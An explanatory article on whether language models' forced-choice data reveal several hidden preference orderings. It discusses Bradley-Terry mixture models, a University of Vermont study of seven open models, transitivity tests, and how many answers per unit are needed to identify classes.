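# Spurious Preference Classes in Language-Model Choice Data

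## What is a latent preference class, and when is it spurious?

A latent preference class is a hidden group in a set of choices. When a person, a crowd or a machine is asked many times which of two things it prefers, the answers may not fit any single ranking. A statistician can then suppose that the answers come from several groups, each with its own chances of choosing one thing over another, and estimate the groups from the answers alone. The groups are called "latent" because the data don't show which answer belongs to which group. Psychologists and economists have long used such models to study people's choices. Researchers now also fit them to the choices of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and often find that more than one class is needed to fit the data, even though every answer comes from the same program.

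A latent preference class is spurious when fitting the data requires it but it does not correspond to a distinct ranking of the items. The extra class may come from how the researcher asked the question, or from a formula too simple for the data.

### Forced choices and utility

The data come from forced choices, in which a researcher shows a model two items and requires it to name one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt. They presented two states of the world as options A and B, asked which one the model would prefer, and ended by instructing it to respond with only "A" or "B". The options were short texts such as "You receive a pet parrot". Because a model can give different answers to the same question, they recorded how often it chose each option. They also showed each pair in both orders and added up the counts.

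Utility is a number assigned to each item so that items with higher numbers tend to be chosen. Such numbers always exist if a chooser can compare any two items, always makes the same choice from the same pair, and never chooses in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). In that case only their order matters, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 10, 100. If the chooser's answers to the same pair vary, the distances between the numbers matter too. Two items close together in utility should split the choices about evenly, and the split should become more uneven as the distance grows.

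The Bradley-Terry model turns the distance into a probability. Writing u(A) for the utility of A,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. The S-shaped curve on the right is the logistic function. A utility gap of 0 gives a choice probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap counts, so adding ten to every utility changes nothing. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain, analysts usually remove this freedom by making the utilities sum to zero.

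According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. One of the paper's derivations starts from odds. A gap of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, and under the model odds multiply along a chain. If A is 2 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 3 above C and should beat it 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues used Thurstone's model, which replaces the logistic curve with one from the normal distribution and usually gives a very similar fit.

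The Bradley-Terry model is attractive because it uses few parameters. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, each with its own choice probability, and the model describes them all with 49 free parameters. But it can't reproduce some patterns. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no set of utilities can make rock beat scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beat rock. The model also implies a stricter rule, strong stochastic transitivity: if A is usually chosen over B, and B over C, then A is chosen over C at least as often as A is chosen over B and at least as often as B is chosen over C. When data break that rule by more than chance allows, one set of utilities is not enough to describe them.

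### A mixture is a draw in two steps

A mixture model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and uses it several times over. Each answer arises in two steps: first a random draw picks a class, and then a second draw picks an item, using the utilities of that class. With two classes, and with w for the share of answers that come from class 1, the formula is

P(A over B) = w × σ(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + (1 − w) × σ(u₂(A) − u₂(B))

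where σ is the logistic function and u₁ and u₂ are the utilities in the two classes. Suppose class 1 supplies 70% of the answers and has a gap of 2 in favour of A, while class 2 has the same gap in favour of B. The overall chance of A is then 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.65.

The mixture is appealing because it can produce a cycle in the pooled answers even when neither class contains one. Suppose class 1 supplies 60% of the answers, with utilities of 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for A. Class 2 supplies the other 40%, with utilities of 8 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. In the pooled answers, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and C beats A 53% of the time. Between neighbouring items, class 2's strong preferences outweigh class 1's weaker, opposite ones. Class 2 is already close to certain on those pairs, so the wider gap between A and C can add almost nothing to its preference.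 The wider gap does strengthen class 1's preference, so the larger class prevails on that pair.

In studies of people, a class is usually a group of people, each of whom gives many answers. With language models, the unit assigned to a class can be as small as one comparison. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture that draws the class afresh for every comparison, so a class is a share of one model's answers.

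### How a language model answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that, for one-letter answers, this procedure exactly matches a model of choice that economists have used since the 1970s. The difference between the scores of "A" and "B" corresponds to the utility gap. At the simplest sampling setting, a score difference of 2 means that the higher-scoring letter comes up in 88% of the answers that name one of the two letters. Researchers can read the scores directly if the developer publishes the model's weights, but otherwise they have to ask the same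 question many times and count the answers.

So random sampling is enough to explain the variation. If a prompt fixes the probability of "A" at 0.65, a hundred repetitions will yield about 65 "A" answers and 35 "B" answers, and we don't need a second class to explain the "B" answers.

When a model writes something before it answers, its probabilities at the moment of decision can differ from run to run, because it computes each token from the text so far. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, imagine asking a model to choose between two brands of diapers. One run might open with "I would choose", another with a remark about the information provided. They prove that the choice probabilities, averaged over runs, equal the overall frequency of each choice, provided that the program samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A model that reasons before answering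 thus draws in two steps, first a text and then a choice given that text. This does not show that the texts fall into a few kinds, each with a stable ranking of its own.

*Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the service as "stateless" by default, meaning that it does not keep the conversation and the programmer sends all of it again with each request. An optional feature, still in beta, stores a conversation for a short time. If a researcher puts every question in a new conversation, no answer can influence a later one, and nothing like a mood can last from one question to the next. Any difference between two answers comes from the prompts, the random draws, or small technical variations such as the way a hosted service routes its queries, which Sun and Zhang also mention.

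The scores are for the letters "A" and "B" in one particular prompt. To learn about the parrot from them, the researcher has to assume that the score of the letter beside it depends on the parrot and little else.

### What a fitted class can be

Sometimes a class is only a convenient way to improve a model's fit. *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations* (Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer, 2012) discusses models that group people by how their behaviour changes as they grow up. A few groups can approximate a smooth spread of individual differences, much as the bars of a histogram approximate a curve. Two leading users of the method, Daniel Nagin and Richard Tremblay, wrote that the assumption of distinct groups was "unlikely to be strictly correct", but researchers often want to interpret the groups literally.

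How well the model fits can't settle which reading is right either. Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020) point out in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* that analysts use the same statistics to choose the number of classes whether they are looking for real subgroups or approximating an odd shape. If a single population has a long tail on one side and the model assumes symmetrical bell curves, the model will need at least one more class to cover the tail. The researchers tested this on 6,000 artificial data sets, each containing one group, and counted how often the statistics favoured two. Of the four families of curves they tried, only the most flexible, which allows for both lopsidedness and heavy tails, kept the false alarm rate below 5% throughout.

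The same thing happens with real data. *Psychosocial distress is a stronger correlate of psychiatric symptom burden*, a study of young adults, modelled scores on a set of psychiatric symptom items with the Poisson distribution, which requires the variance of a count to equal its mean. The actual variance was about 1.6 times what the model allows. Two classes did better than one on a standard measure of fit, but the researchers concluded that the second class was accounting for the extra variance. They kept a single class and used a distribution that permits such variance, although they could not compare one class with two under that distribution because their attempts to fit two failed. Extra classes can also appear when answers are related to each other. Models of this family typically assume that, within a class, one answer carries no information about another, and according to *Detecting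 Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis*, the usual result when this assumption fails is too many classes. Choices that do not follow the Bradley-Terry curve could also produce an extra class, though how often this happens with language models is an empirical question.

A class can also be a testing condition. Suppose a model chooses A 80% of the time when A comes first in the prompt and 40% of the time when it comes second. A researcher who shows both orders equally often and pools the counts will record 60%. Those counts come from a genuine mixture of two sets of probabilities in equal shares, and a fit that recovers both sets is correct, but the two classes are the two prompt orders. Two wordings of the same question can also produce two classes, as can two levels of noise. If the gap between A and B is 2 in one class and 0.2 in another, A wins 88% of the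 time in the first and 55% in the second, but both classes rank A above B and differ only in how closely the choices follow that ranking.

A class can also be a distinct preference ordering. Its utilities rank at least some items in the opposite order from the other classes, and this ranking stays the same when the researcher swaps the items' positions, changes their letters or rephrases the question.

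A class is spurious when the fit requires it but it reflects a convenience or a testing condition, with no distinct preference ordering behind it. Calling a class spurious doesn't imply a mistake in the computation. The data may well rule out a single set of utilities, and the additional class may predict new answers better than any simpler model would. The error is in interpreting the class as a preference. A class can also be partly spurious, since a real difference in ranking and an effect of word order can be combined in the same estimated group.

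Whether a class is spurious matters because researchers have offered such classes as evidence about what a model values. For questions of morality and humour, Chawla and colleagues interpret theirs as "coherent but distinct systems of value" inside one model, though they add in a footnote that they mean only that the model behaves as if it had several orderings. If that interpretation is right, a single average ranking misdescribes the model, because each user receives one sampled answer, which may come from any of the orderings. If the classes are effects of layout or noise, the questionnaire needs improving, and a developer who tried to correct the model's second system of values would be correcting its response to the order of two lines of text. Even a real second ordering would not by itself be a subagent, meaning a part of the system that has stable goals of its own and affects what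 the whole does.

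## What evidence is there that one language model holds several preference orderings?

Most of the evidence comes from a September 2026 study by Chawla and colleagues at the University of Vermont. They argued that no single set of utilities can account for the choices of seven language models, and that a mixture of several orderings predicts those choices better. Their case against a single set of utilities is stronger than their case for the mixture. Other researchers have found that one utility per item predicts most of a model's choices. Both findings can be true of the same model.

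### Seven models and four tasks

The seven models have published weights and 7 to 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. Two tasks have correct answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life (the time in which half of a sample decays). The other two require a judgement: which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway self-driving car should sacrifice. The people come from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected the public's answers to such dilemmas. Each is a type of person, such as a male executive or a pregnant woman, and in some cases is also crossing with or against a signal.

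The researchers guarded against effects of layout. They wrote four versions of the instructions for each task, using two wordings, each with and without a role such as professional comedian. They showed every pair in both orders and labelled the options with random letters instead of A and B. They asked each question the same number of times under all eight combinations of prompt and order. They kept each model's default temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and discarded any answer that named neither letter.

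### Could one set of utilities produce these choices?

Chawla and colleagues' test measures how far the choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the rule requires it to choose A over C at least 70% of the time. If it does so only 55% of the time, the deficit is 0.15. They ranked the items by average win rate against all the others (the Borda count), then averaged the deficits over every set of three items taken in that order, counting zero wherever the rule held.

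Some deficits will appear by chance because each win rate is estimated from a limited number of answers. To find out how large the average deficit would be by chance alone, the researchers fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' average win rates into a choice probability. The curve must equal 0.5 when the difference is zero and never fall as the difference grows, but it can otherwise take any shape, so the test does not depend on the logistic formula. They then used the fitted probabilities to simulate 1,000 data sets the size of the real one and calculated the average deficit in each. If the real average is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

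It was larger for almost every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

There is good evidence that the intransitivity was not created by pooling answers from different prompts and orders. The researchers repeated the test separately within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, with a new curve and new simulations each time. The excess intransitivity remained in all eight for all 27 pairs of model and task that they list (Qwen 3.6 on half-lives is missing). Every test was significant at the 5% level, and most reached the lowest p-value that 1,000 simulations allow. The typical size of the excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 0.092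 for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine.

Fixing the order in which the options appear does not remove a bias towards the first position, which can still distort the choices. The test also assumes that one curve applies to all pairs, so a single ranking with more noise on some items than on others could fail it. Using win rates in place of utilities is an approximation that works best when the utilities are close together.

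The letters may also be a problem. The algorithm printed in the paper draws two letters once for each pair, before it goes through the prompts and orders. If each letter then stays with its item, as the wording suggests, one joke might be K and the other T in all eight conditions. A model that tends to answer K would favour the same joke every time, and reversing the order would not cancel the effect. Because the letters differ from pair to pair, this would add a small random bias to each pair, and such biases produce intransitivity within every prompt and order. Elsewhere the paper describes the letters as sampled "at inference time", which could mean a fresh draw for every question.

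Chawla and colleagues mention that one could repeat the test with the letters held fixed, but they did not do so. If the program drew the letters once per item pair, they couldn't do it with these data. A test of transitivity needs many sets of three items compared under the same letters, but there are 325 possible pairs of letters, so each would label only about four of the 1,225 item pairs.

### The mixture and its component counts

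To describe the inconsistent choices, the researchers fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models with one addition. Language models sometimes decline to choose, or write that they are picking at random, so each component has a share α of answers that it settles by a coin flip. Within component k, the formula is

P(A over B) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × σ(uₖ(A) − uₖ(B))

With a utility gap of 2 and α at 0.2, A wins about 80% of the time instead of 88%.

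The researchers allowed at most five components and did not fix the number in advance. Their method sets the shares as if by breaking a stick: the first component gets a piece, the second gets a piece of what is left, and so on. Before any data are used, this favours a few large shares, and components that are not needed to fit the data end up with almost nothing.

They summarised the result as an effective component count. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the shares, the count is

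exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ)

The count is 2 for two equal components, 1.38 for two components with shares of 90% and 10%, and 5, the highest possible value, for five equal components. The table shows the count for each model and task, followed in brackets by the excess deficit from the transitivity test (the median over the eight combinations of prompt and order). An asterisk marks a fit that failed the researchers' own convergence checks.

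| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (0.078) | 4.08 (0.021) | 1.64* (0.024) | 2.99 (0.017) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (0.026) | 1.99 (0.019) | 2.00 (0.012) | 2.18 (0.017) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (0.086) | 1.00 (0.041) | 1.00 (0.028) | 1.00 (0.024) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (0.033) | 1.00 (0.031) | 3.12 (0.011) | 1.00 (0.011) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (0.092) | 1.00 (0.077) | 3.49* (0.058) | 4.86 (0.063) |
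| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* (0.039) | 4.48 (0.055) | 1.88 (0.038) | 3.03 (0.030) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (0.086) | 2.97* (not listed) | 1.00 (0.017) | 1.11 (0.0002) |

Nineteen of the 28 fits clearly have more than one component. Two of them, at 4.89 and 4.86, are so close to the limit of five that a higher limit might have produced more components. The count depends only on how the weight is spread across the components, so two components that differ only in noise still count as two.

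If several orderings caused the intransitivity, the most intransitive data should need the most components. The table doesn't show this pattern. OLMo 3 has one of the largest excess deficits on half-lives, yet its fit has a single component. Gemma 4 also has a single component on the Moral Machine, although its choices there are almost three times as intransitive as its choices about jokes, where it has three components. Something other than a mixture of orderings must explain much of the intransitivity in the one-component fits. Random biases on individual pairs, which the letters could cause, would produce this kind of intransitivity, particularly on half-lives, where a small model often has little relevant knowledge.

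### Moral rankings and misplaced cities

Chawla and colleagues found the clearest set of components when they fitted the same mixture to the public's answers in the Moral Machine. There were three components, with an effective count of 2.57. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favours children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favours doctors, executives and people who obey the law over children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, has no simple description. Many people gave these answers and can be expected to disagree, so the result suggests that the method can find recognisable groups when they exist.

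The results for language models are harder to interpret. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Gemma 3, an older and smaller model from the same family, has two components that fit neither of the two main human patterns. One of them spares pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers. Of the two models that the researchers describe closely, only the one with a single ordering makes choices that resemble a moral outlook.

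They also compared components across models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS have overall rankings that disagree, but some of their components agree. Shared components would be some evidence that the orderings are real. But five components in one model and four in the other make twenty possible matches, and some will agree by chance.

City populations are a useful comparison because ranking them doesn't involve values. Four of the seven models have more than one component on this task, and OLMo 3 has an effective count of 4.86, almost the highest in the study. Much of the disagreement between components concerns particular cities. For example, Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with a combined weight of 41%, place it third among the 50 cities, while the largest component places it 41st. Qwen 2.5's components disagree similarly about Louisville.

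Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". They speak of systems of value only for the moral and humorous tasks, where they compare the model to a parliament. But the statistics are the same in both cases, which differ only in the subject of the question. If uncertainty about Denver can produce several components, so can uncertainty about whether a joke is funny. The researchers acknowledge that their components lack independent validation, and suggest looking for matching patterns in models' written reasoning or internal activity.

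### Predicting pairs the model has not seen

A five-component mixture can fit the data much more flexibly than a single Bradley-Terry model, because for 50 items it has 254 free parameters rather than 49. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested whether the mixture could predict new data. They divided the pairs at random into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, and predicted the choice rates in the fifth, using each group once as the test. They compared the mixture with a plain Bradley-Terry model and with a single-component version that included coin flips. They scored each model by its mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the predicted and observed choice rates, averaged over pairs.

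The mixture matched or beat both alternatives in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. This is the best evidence in its favour, because the researchers held out whole pairs. If they had held out only some of the answers about each pair, a flexible model could have learned that pair's peculiarities from the rest. Instead, the mixture had to predict the choice between, say, joke 7 and joke 31 from choices that compared each of them only with other jokes. A random bias from the letters on that one pair would not help with this. The letters may therefore explain some of the intransitivity, but not the mixture's better predictions on unseen pairs.

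The gains do not show that several orderings produce the regularity, because other causes can also affect many pairs at once. An item-specific effect, such as uncertainty about Denver, affects every pair that includes the item, and a mistake in the assumed curve affects all pairs. Chawla and colleagues list three explanations that other researchers have proposed for apparent intransitivity: a chooser may compare items on several attributes at once, the noise in its judgements of different items may be correlated, or its choices may combine several orderings. They modelled only the last. They also acknowledge that their data cannot separate correlated noise from several orderings unless a model represents the correlations explicitly. The mixture has outperformed two simple single-utility models but has not yet been compared with more serious alternatives.

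The advantage was small or absent on jokes and city populations. The paper attributes this to "near-unimodal" fits, meaning fits with close to one component. This contradicts its own component counts, since five of the seven models have more than one component on jokes and four do on cities. Components that add so little to prediction are weak evidence of anything in the model.

### Pooled counts and simulated data

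The controls for prompt and order apply only to the transitivity test. Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to each item's total wins in each pair, summed over all four prompts and both orders. These totals don't show which answers came from which condition, so some of the mixture's components could reflect differences between prompts or orders. A stronger analysis would fit the mixture within each condition and check whether the same components reappear. The researchers leave to future work a more flexible model that could account for details such as prompt order.

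They tested whether their method could recover components built into artificial data. They ran 720 fits on data sets with one, two, three or five components, varying the similarity of the rankings and the share of coin flips. With one true component, the method recovered the utilities almost perfectly. It did worse with many components that had similar rankings, and it failed when coin flips dominated.

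All of the artificial data came from the mixture model, so the fitted formula was always correct. The study therefore shows that the method does not find extra components when one ordering produces the choices through a logistic curve with some coin flips. It did not test the case where there is one ordering but the formula is wrong, for instance because the language model also has a strong tendency to choose the first option. Guerra-Peña and colleagues ran simulations of this kind on a different family of models.

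### Studies in which one utility is enough

Several other studies have found that a single utility for each item accounts for most of a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models about 500 possible events. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three events (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) fell below 1%. A single utility for each event also predicted choices more accurately as models grew. Buchanan and Foster studied economic choices and found no cycles in 95.7% to 100% of the sets of three options they checked, depending on the model.

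Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 to compare all 10,296 pairs of 144 descriptions of how an AI might behave in teaching, ten times each. In a random sample of 10,000 triplets, he found 22 circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), whereas coin flips would have produced about 2,500. When he fitted a single utility to each description, the utilities matched the choice GPT-5.1 made more often in 92.79% of pairs, although he measured this on the same pairs he had used for fitting.

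In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the approach of Mazeika and colleagues with seven newer models and tested the fitted utilities on unseen pairs. The paper mainly examined whether preferred outcomes would motivate better work, and found that they did not. As a first step, Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving various animals, and adopting various policies. For each of the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, they held out 5% of the pairs, or 459 to 701 pairs. The utilities predicted the choice in 94.4% of held-out pairs on average, and in at least 88.9% for every combination.

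Some of these predictions were easy because the outcomes about saving lives varied in number as well as kind, and models almost always assigned more utility to saving more members of the same group. Average accuracy was lowest, at 92.1%, for policies, which had no numbers attached. Zhou and Ackerman also set the temperature to zero, which makes the program choose the highest-scoring token every time. A model that would normally choose A in 70% of its answers then chooses A in all of them. If different answers come from different orderings, this setting hides that. Autenrieth used a temperature of 1, as did Mazeika and colleagues, so this objection does not apply to their results.

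### Why accuracy and squared error can disagree

Even with random sampling, a mixture of orderings can produce high accuracy and few circles. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers follow the order A, B, C and 30% follow the order B, C, A, with no noise in either. In the pooled answers, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C every time, and A beats C 70% of the time. The single ranking A, B, C predicts the majority choice in all three pairs, so its accuracy is 100% and there is no circle. But strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as B beats C, which is every time, so the deficit is 0.30. These data would pass the tests used in most single-utility studies but fail the one used by Chawla and colleagues.

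Accuracy, as Mazeika and colleagues and Autenrieth measured it, depends only on whether a model correctly predicts which item wins more than half the time, so predictions of 51% and 99% count the same. Squared error depends on how far each prediction is from the actual win rate, so it can rank models differently. Suppose the first item wins 90% of the time in one held-out pair and 52% in another. A model that predicts 60% and 53% gets both majorities right, but its mean squared error is 0.045. Another model that predicts 89% and 49% has a mean squared error of only 0.0005, even though it gets one majority wrong.

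Accuracy is adequate for predicting what a model usually chooses, but it is a poor way to look for a minority ordering, which mainly affects how far the choice rates fall short of certainty. Squared error is more sensitive to such an ordering, but it falls with any improvement in the predicted rates, including a better description of noise. Chawla and colleagues report only squared error, so we cannot tell whether the mixture would predict more of the majority choices. Their models are also smaller than most of those in the single-utility studies, and the items are different.

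### A test that a mixture of orderings can fail

A mixture can break strong stochastic transitivity, but it cannot produce just any set of choice rates. Every ordering that places x above y and y above z also places x above z. If x beats y in 90% of the draws and y beats z in 90%, both must hold in at least 80% of them, and so x must beat z at least 80% of the time. In general,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

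This triangle inequality holds for any number of orderings, whatever their shares. It also applies to the mixture of Chawla and colleagues, because a Bradley-Terry component and a coin flip are each equivalent to drawing an ordering at random. Chawla and colleagues do not report testing it.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether choices could come from a mixture of orderings. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each described a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. They used six sets of descriptions, ranging from the most to the least severe, and showed each set in both orders. This gave 60 sets of choice rates, each with 21 pairs. They read the probabilities directly from the models' scores, so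 the rates had no sampling error.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking in which the higher-ranked violation won at least half the time. Only 13 sets were compatible with any mixture of orderings. For these models and questions, one loosely followed ranking therefore describes the choices more often than a mixture does. However, the mixture test is strict enough to reject a model that chooses x over y and y over z 99.9% of the time but x over z only 95% of the time, even though that model clearly ranks x above y and y above z. The tests also treated each presentation order separately, so they did not remove any bias towards one position. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases.

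When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choice rates over the six sets and both orders, four of the five models now passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. One of the four was Gemini, which had not passed the mixture test in any of its 12 separate sets. Averaging makes that test easier to pass because it tends to pull the rates towards 50%, and three rates between one third and two thirds can never break the triangle inequality. Chawla and colleagues pooled less, combining different presentations of the same items rather than different items, but their mixture could also fit the pooled counts without fitting the choices made under any one prompt and order.

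## What can pooled choices reveal about classes within one model?

A researcher using a mixture model has to decide what unit the model sorts into classes. In a survey, the unit is usually a person, and the statistician knows which answers came from whom. With one language model, the unit could be a single call (one request and one answer), a piece of written reasoning that governs more than one answer, or a prompt along with every answer the model gives to it.

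### Does one model need more than one class?

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose hotel rooms on behalf of a user. The rooms differed in seven attributes, including the view, the floor and the price, and each model faced 240 pairs. From the choices, the researchers estimated how many Hong Kong dollars each attribute was worth to the model. Economists often analyse such data with a mixed logit, which lets the weights on price and view vary from person to person. Reusens and colleagues wrote that this was "not conceptually warranted" for one model with a fixed prompt. In their view, each answer is an independent draw from a single distribution, so variation between its answers is sampling noise and does not reflect stable differences between choosers.

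Chawla and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from much the same assumption. Their mixture model also treats the answers as independent draws from a single distribution, but one made up of several classes. Independence therefore can't rule out the classes. However, any evidence for them must come from the pattern across different questions, because one call carries no information about the next.

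The hotel data could not have settled whether one model contains more than one preference class. Reusens and colleagues set the temperature to zero and gave a model each pair once in each order, so the "noise" in their fit is whatever the weights fail to explain across different pairs. On a scale where 0 is no better than a constant guess and 1 is perfect prediction, the fit with one set of weights was 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini. That leaves little for a second class to explain in Gemini and more in Llama, though the remainder could have many causes. The researchers warn that a tendency to pick the first option would violate their assumption about the noise.

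Their study also shows that the members of a class can be prompts. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, the estimated value of access to the hotel club rose from about HK$850 to more than HK$92,000, mostly because price had almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices. A researcher who pooled the answers to both prompts would find at least two classes of prompts.

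The choice of unit also determines how much evidence there is. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against treating a model's responses as if they came from separate participants, an error known as pseudoreplication. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, because the answers share the prompt's topic and any influence it has on the model. For one of the paper's measurements, counting every answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

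By that standard, some of the component counts from the Vermont study look too precise. For Gemma 3 on the Moral Machine, Chawla and colleagues give an effective count of 1.93, with a 95% interval from 1.93 to 1.94. The interval is narrow because the fit uses thousands of answers, but those answers came from only four versions of the instructions, so we can infer little from it about the count under a fifth version.

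### Repeating one question

Suppose that half of all calls fall into a class that chooses A 90% of the time, and the other half into a class that chooses A 10% of the time. The overall chance of A is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

which is the chance for a fair coin. The match is exact, and it extends to the whole record of answers. In 100 separate calls, the number of A answers has the same distribution in both cases, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A million calls would not help. Classes at 0.6 and 0.4 would also give 0.5, as would a class that always chooses A and an equally large one that never does.

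Classes would be detectable if each one lasted for several answers. If the model drew a class once and kept it for ten answers, the number of A answers in each group of ten would cluster around nine and one instead of five. A survey can detect such clusters because people stay the same from one question to the next. A researcher who makes separate calls with the same prompt has no such basis for grouping the answers.

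### What a second answer adds

Suppose a researcher can get two answers from each unit, and neither answer affects the other. A unit from the first class chooses A twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a unit from the second does so with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for an average of 0.41. By symmetry, the chance of B twice is also 0.41. If every unit instead chooses like a fair coin, each of these chances is 0.25. The two answers therefore agree 82% of the time if there are classes and 50% of the time if there are none. With only 20 units, the expected number of agreements is about 16 with classes and 10 without.

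Two answers can show that the units differ, but not what the classes are. Suppose instead that about 61% of units choose A 82% of the time and the other 39% never choose it. Each possible pair of answers is exactly as likely as before, so a third answer is needed to tell the two cases apart.

| Hidden structure | A twice | One of each | B twice | A three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class, choosing A 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
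| Half the units at 90%, half at 10% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.365 |
| 61% of units at 82%, 39% at 0% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.336 |

In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved that 2m − 1 answers per unit are always enough to determine a mixture of m classes, whatever the classes look like, and that for every m there are mixtures that 2m − 2 answers cannot determine. Two classes therefore need three answers per unit, and five classes need nine. The theorem covers any kind of observation, so the answers do not have to repeat one question. Each could record a randomly chosen pair and the item that won.

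The theorem assumes that the researcher knows the exact probability of every combination of answers, which in practice requires a large number of units. "Determine" means only that no other mixture with the same number of classes or fewer fits equally well. A mixture with more classes might fit equally well, and so might a smooth spread of units with no classes at all.

### Two answers in one conversation

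A researcher can get two answers from one unit by asking both questions in the same conversation, but the first answer can then affect the second, because the model computes the second from text that includes the first.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measured this effect by placing a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own previous turn and then asking a different question. The planted word shifted the odds of the next answer, although the conversation contained no request for consistency. The researchers traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity, which was the same for all topics. Replacing the activity along that direction with its average left at most 17% of the effect in any model. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) examined second answers to the same question. A model tended to keep its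 first answer when that answer was visible, but this bias nearly disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

A single class can produce the same figures as two. If the first answer is A half the time and the second answer matches it 82% of the time, the chance of getting A twice is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

If the prompt is fixed and the model answers with one letter and no reasoning, two conversations can differ only in that letter when the second question is asked. Apart from small technical variations in the service, any link between the two answers must therefore come from the first letter, which would have the same effect if the researcher had typed it in. A class can persist after the first answer only if something in the text preserves it.

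The reasoning a model writes before answering could steer many of its later choices. For example, the model might sometimes begin by writing that the young deserve protection, and sometimes that the law should decide. To test whether such texts affect the choices, a researcher could save each text, make several copies of the conversation up to that point, and ask a different question in each copy. The answers would share the reasoning, but none could influence another. The reasoning would have to be general, because a text that mentions the pairs being compared may already contain the answers. If answers that share a text follow the same ranking more often than answers that do not, the texts affect the choices. The researcher would still need to find out whether the texts fall into a few classes or vary smoothly.

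### What many pairs can reveal

When each unit gives only one answer, as in the Vermont study, evidence for classes has to come from comparing choice rates across pairs of options. On a single pair, an equal mix of two classes that choose the first option with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 looks the same as a coin flip. But the same two classes must also account for the choice rates on all the other pairs, which limits what the classes can be.

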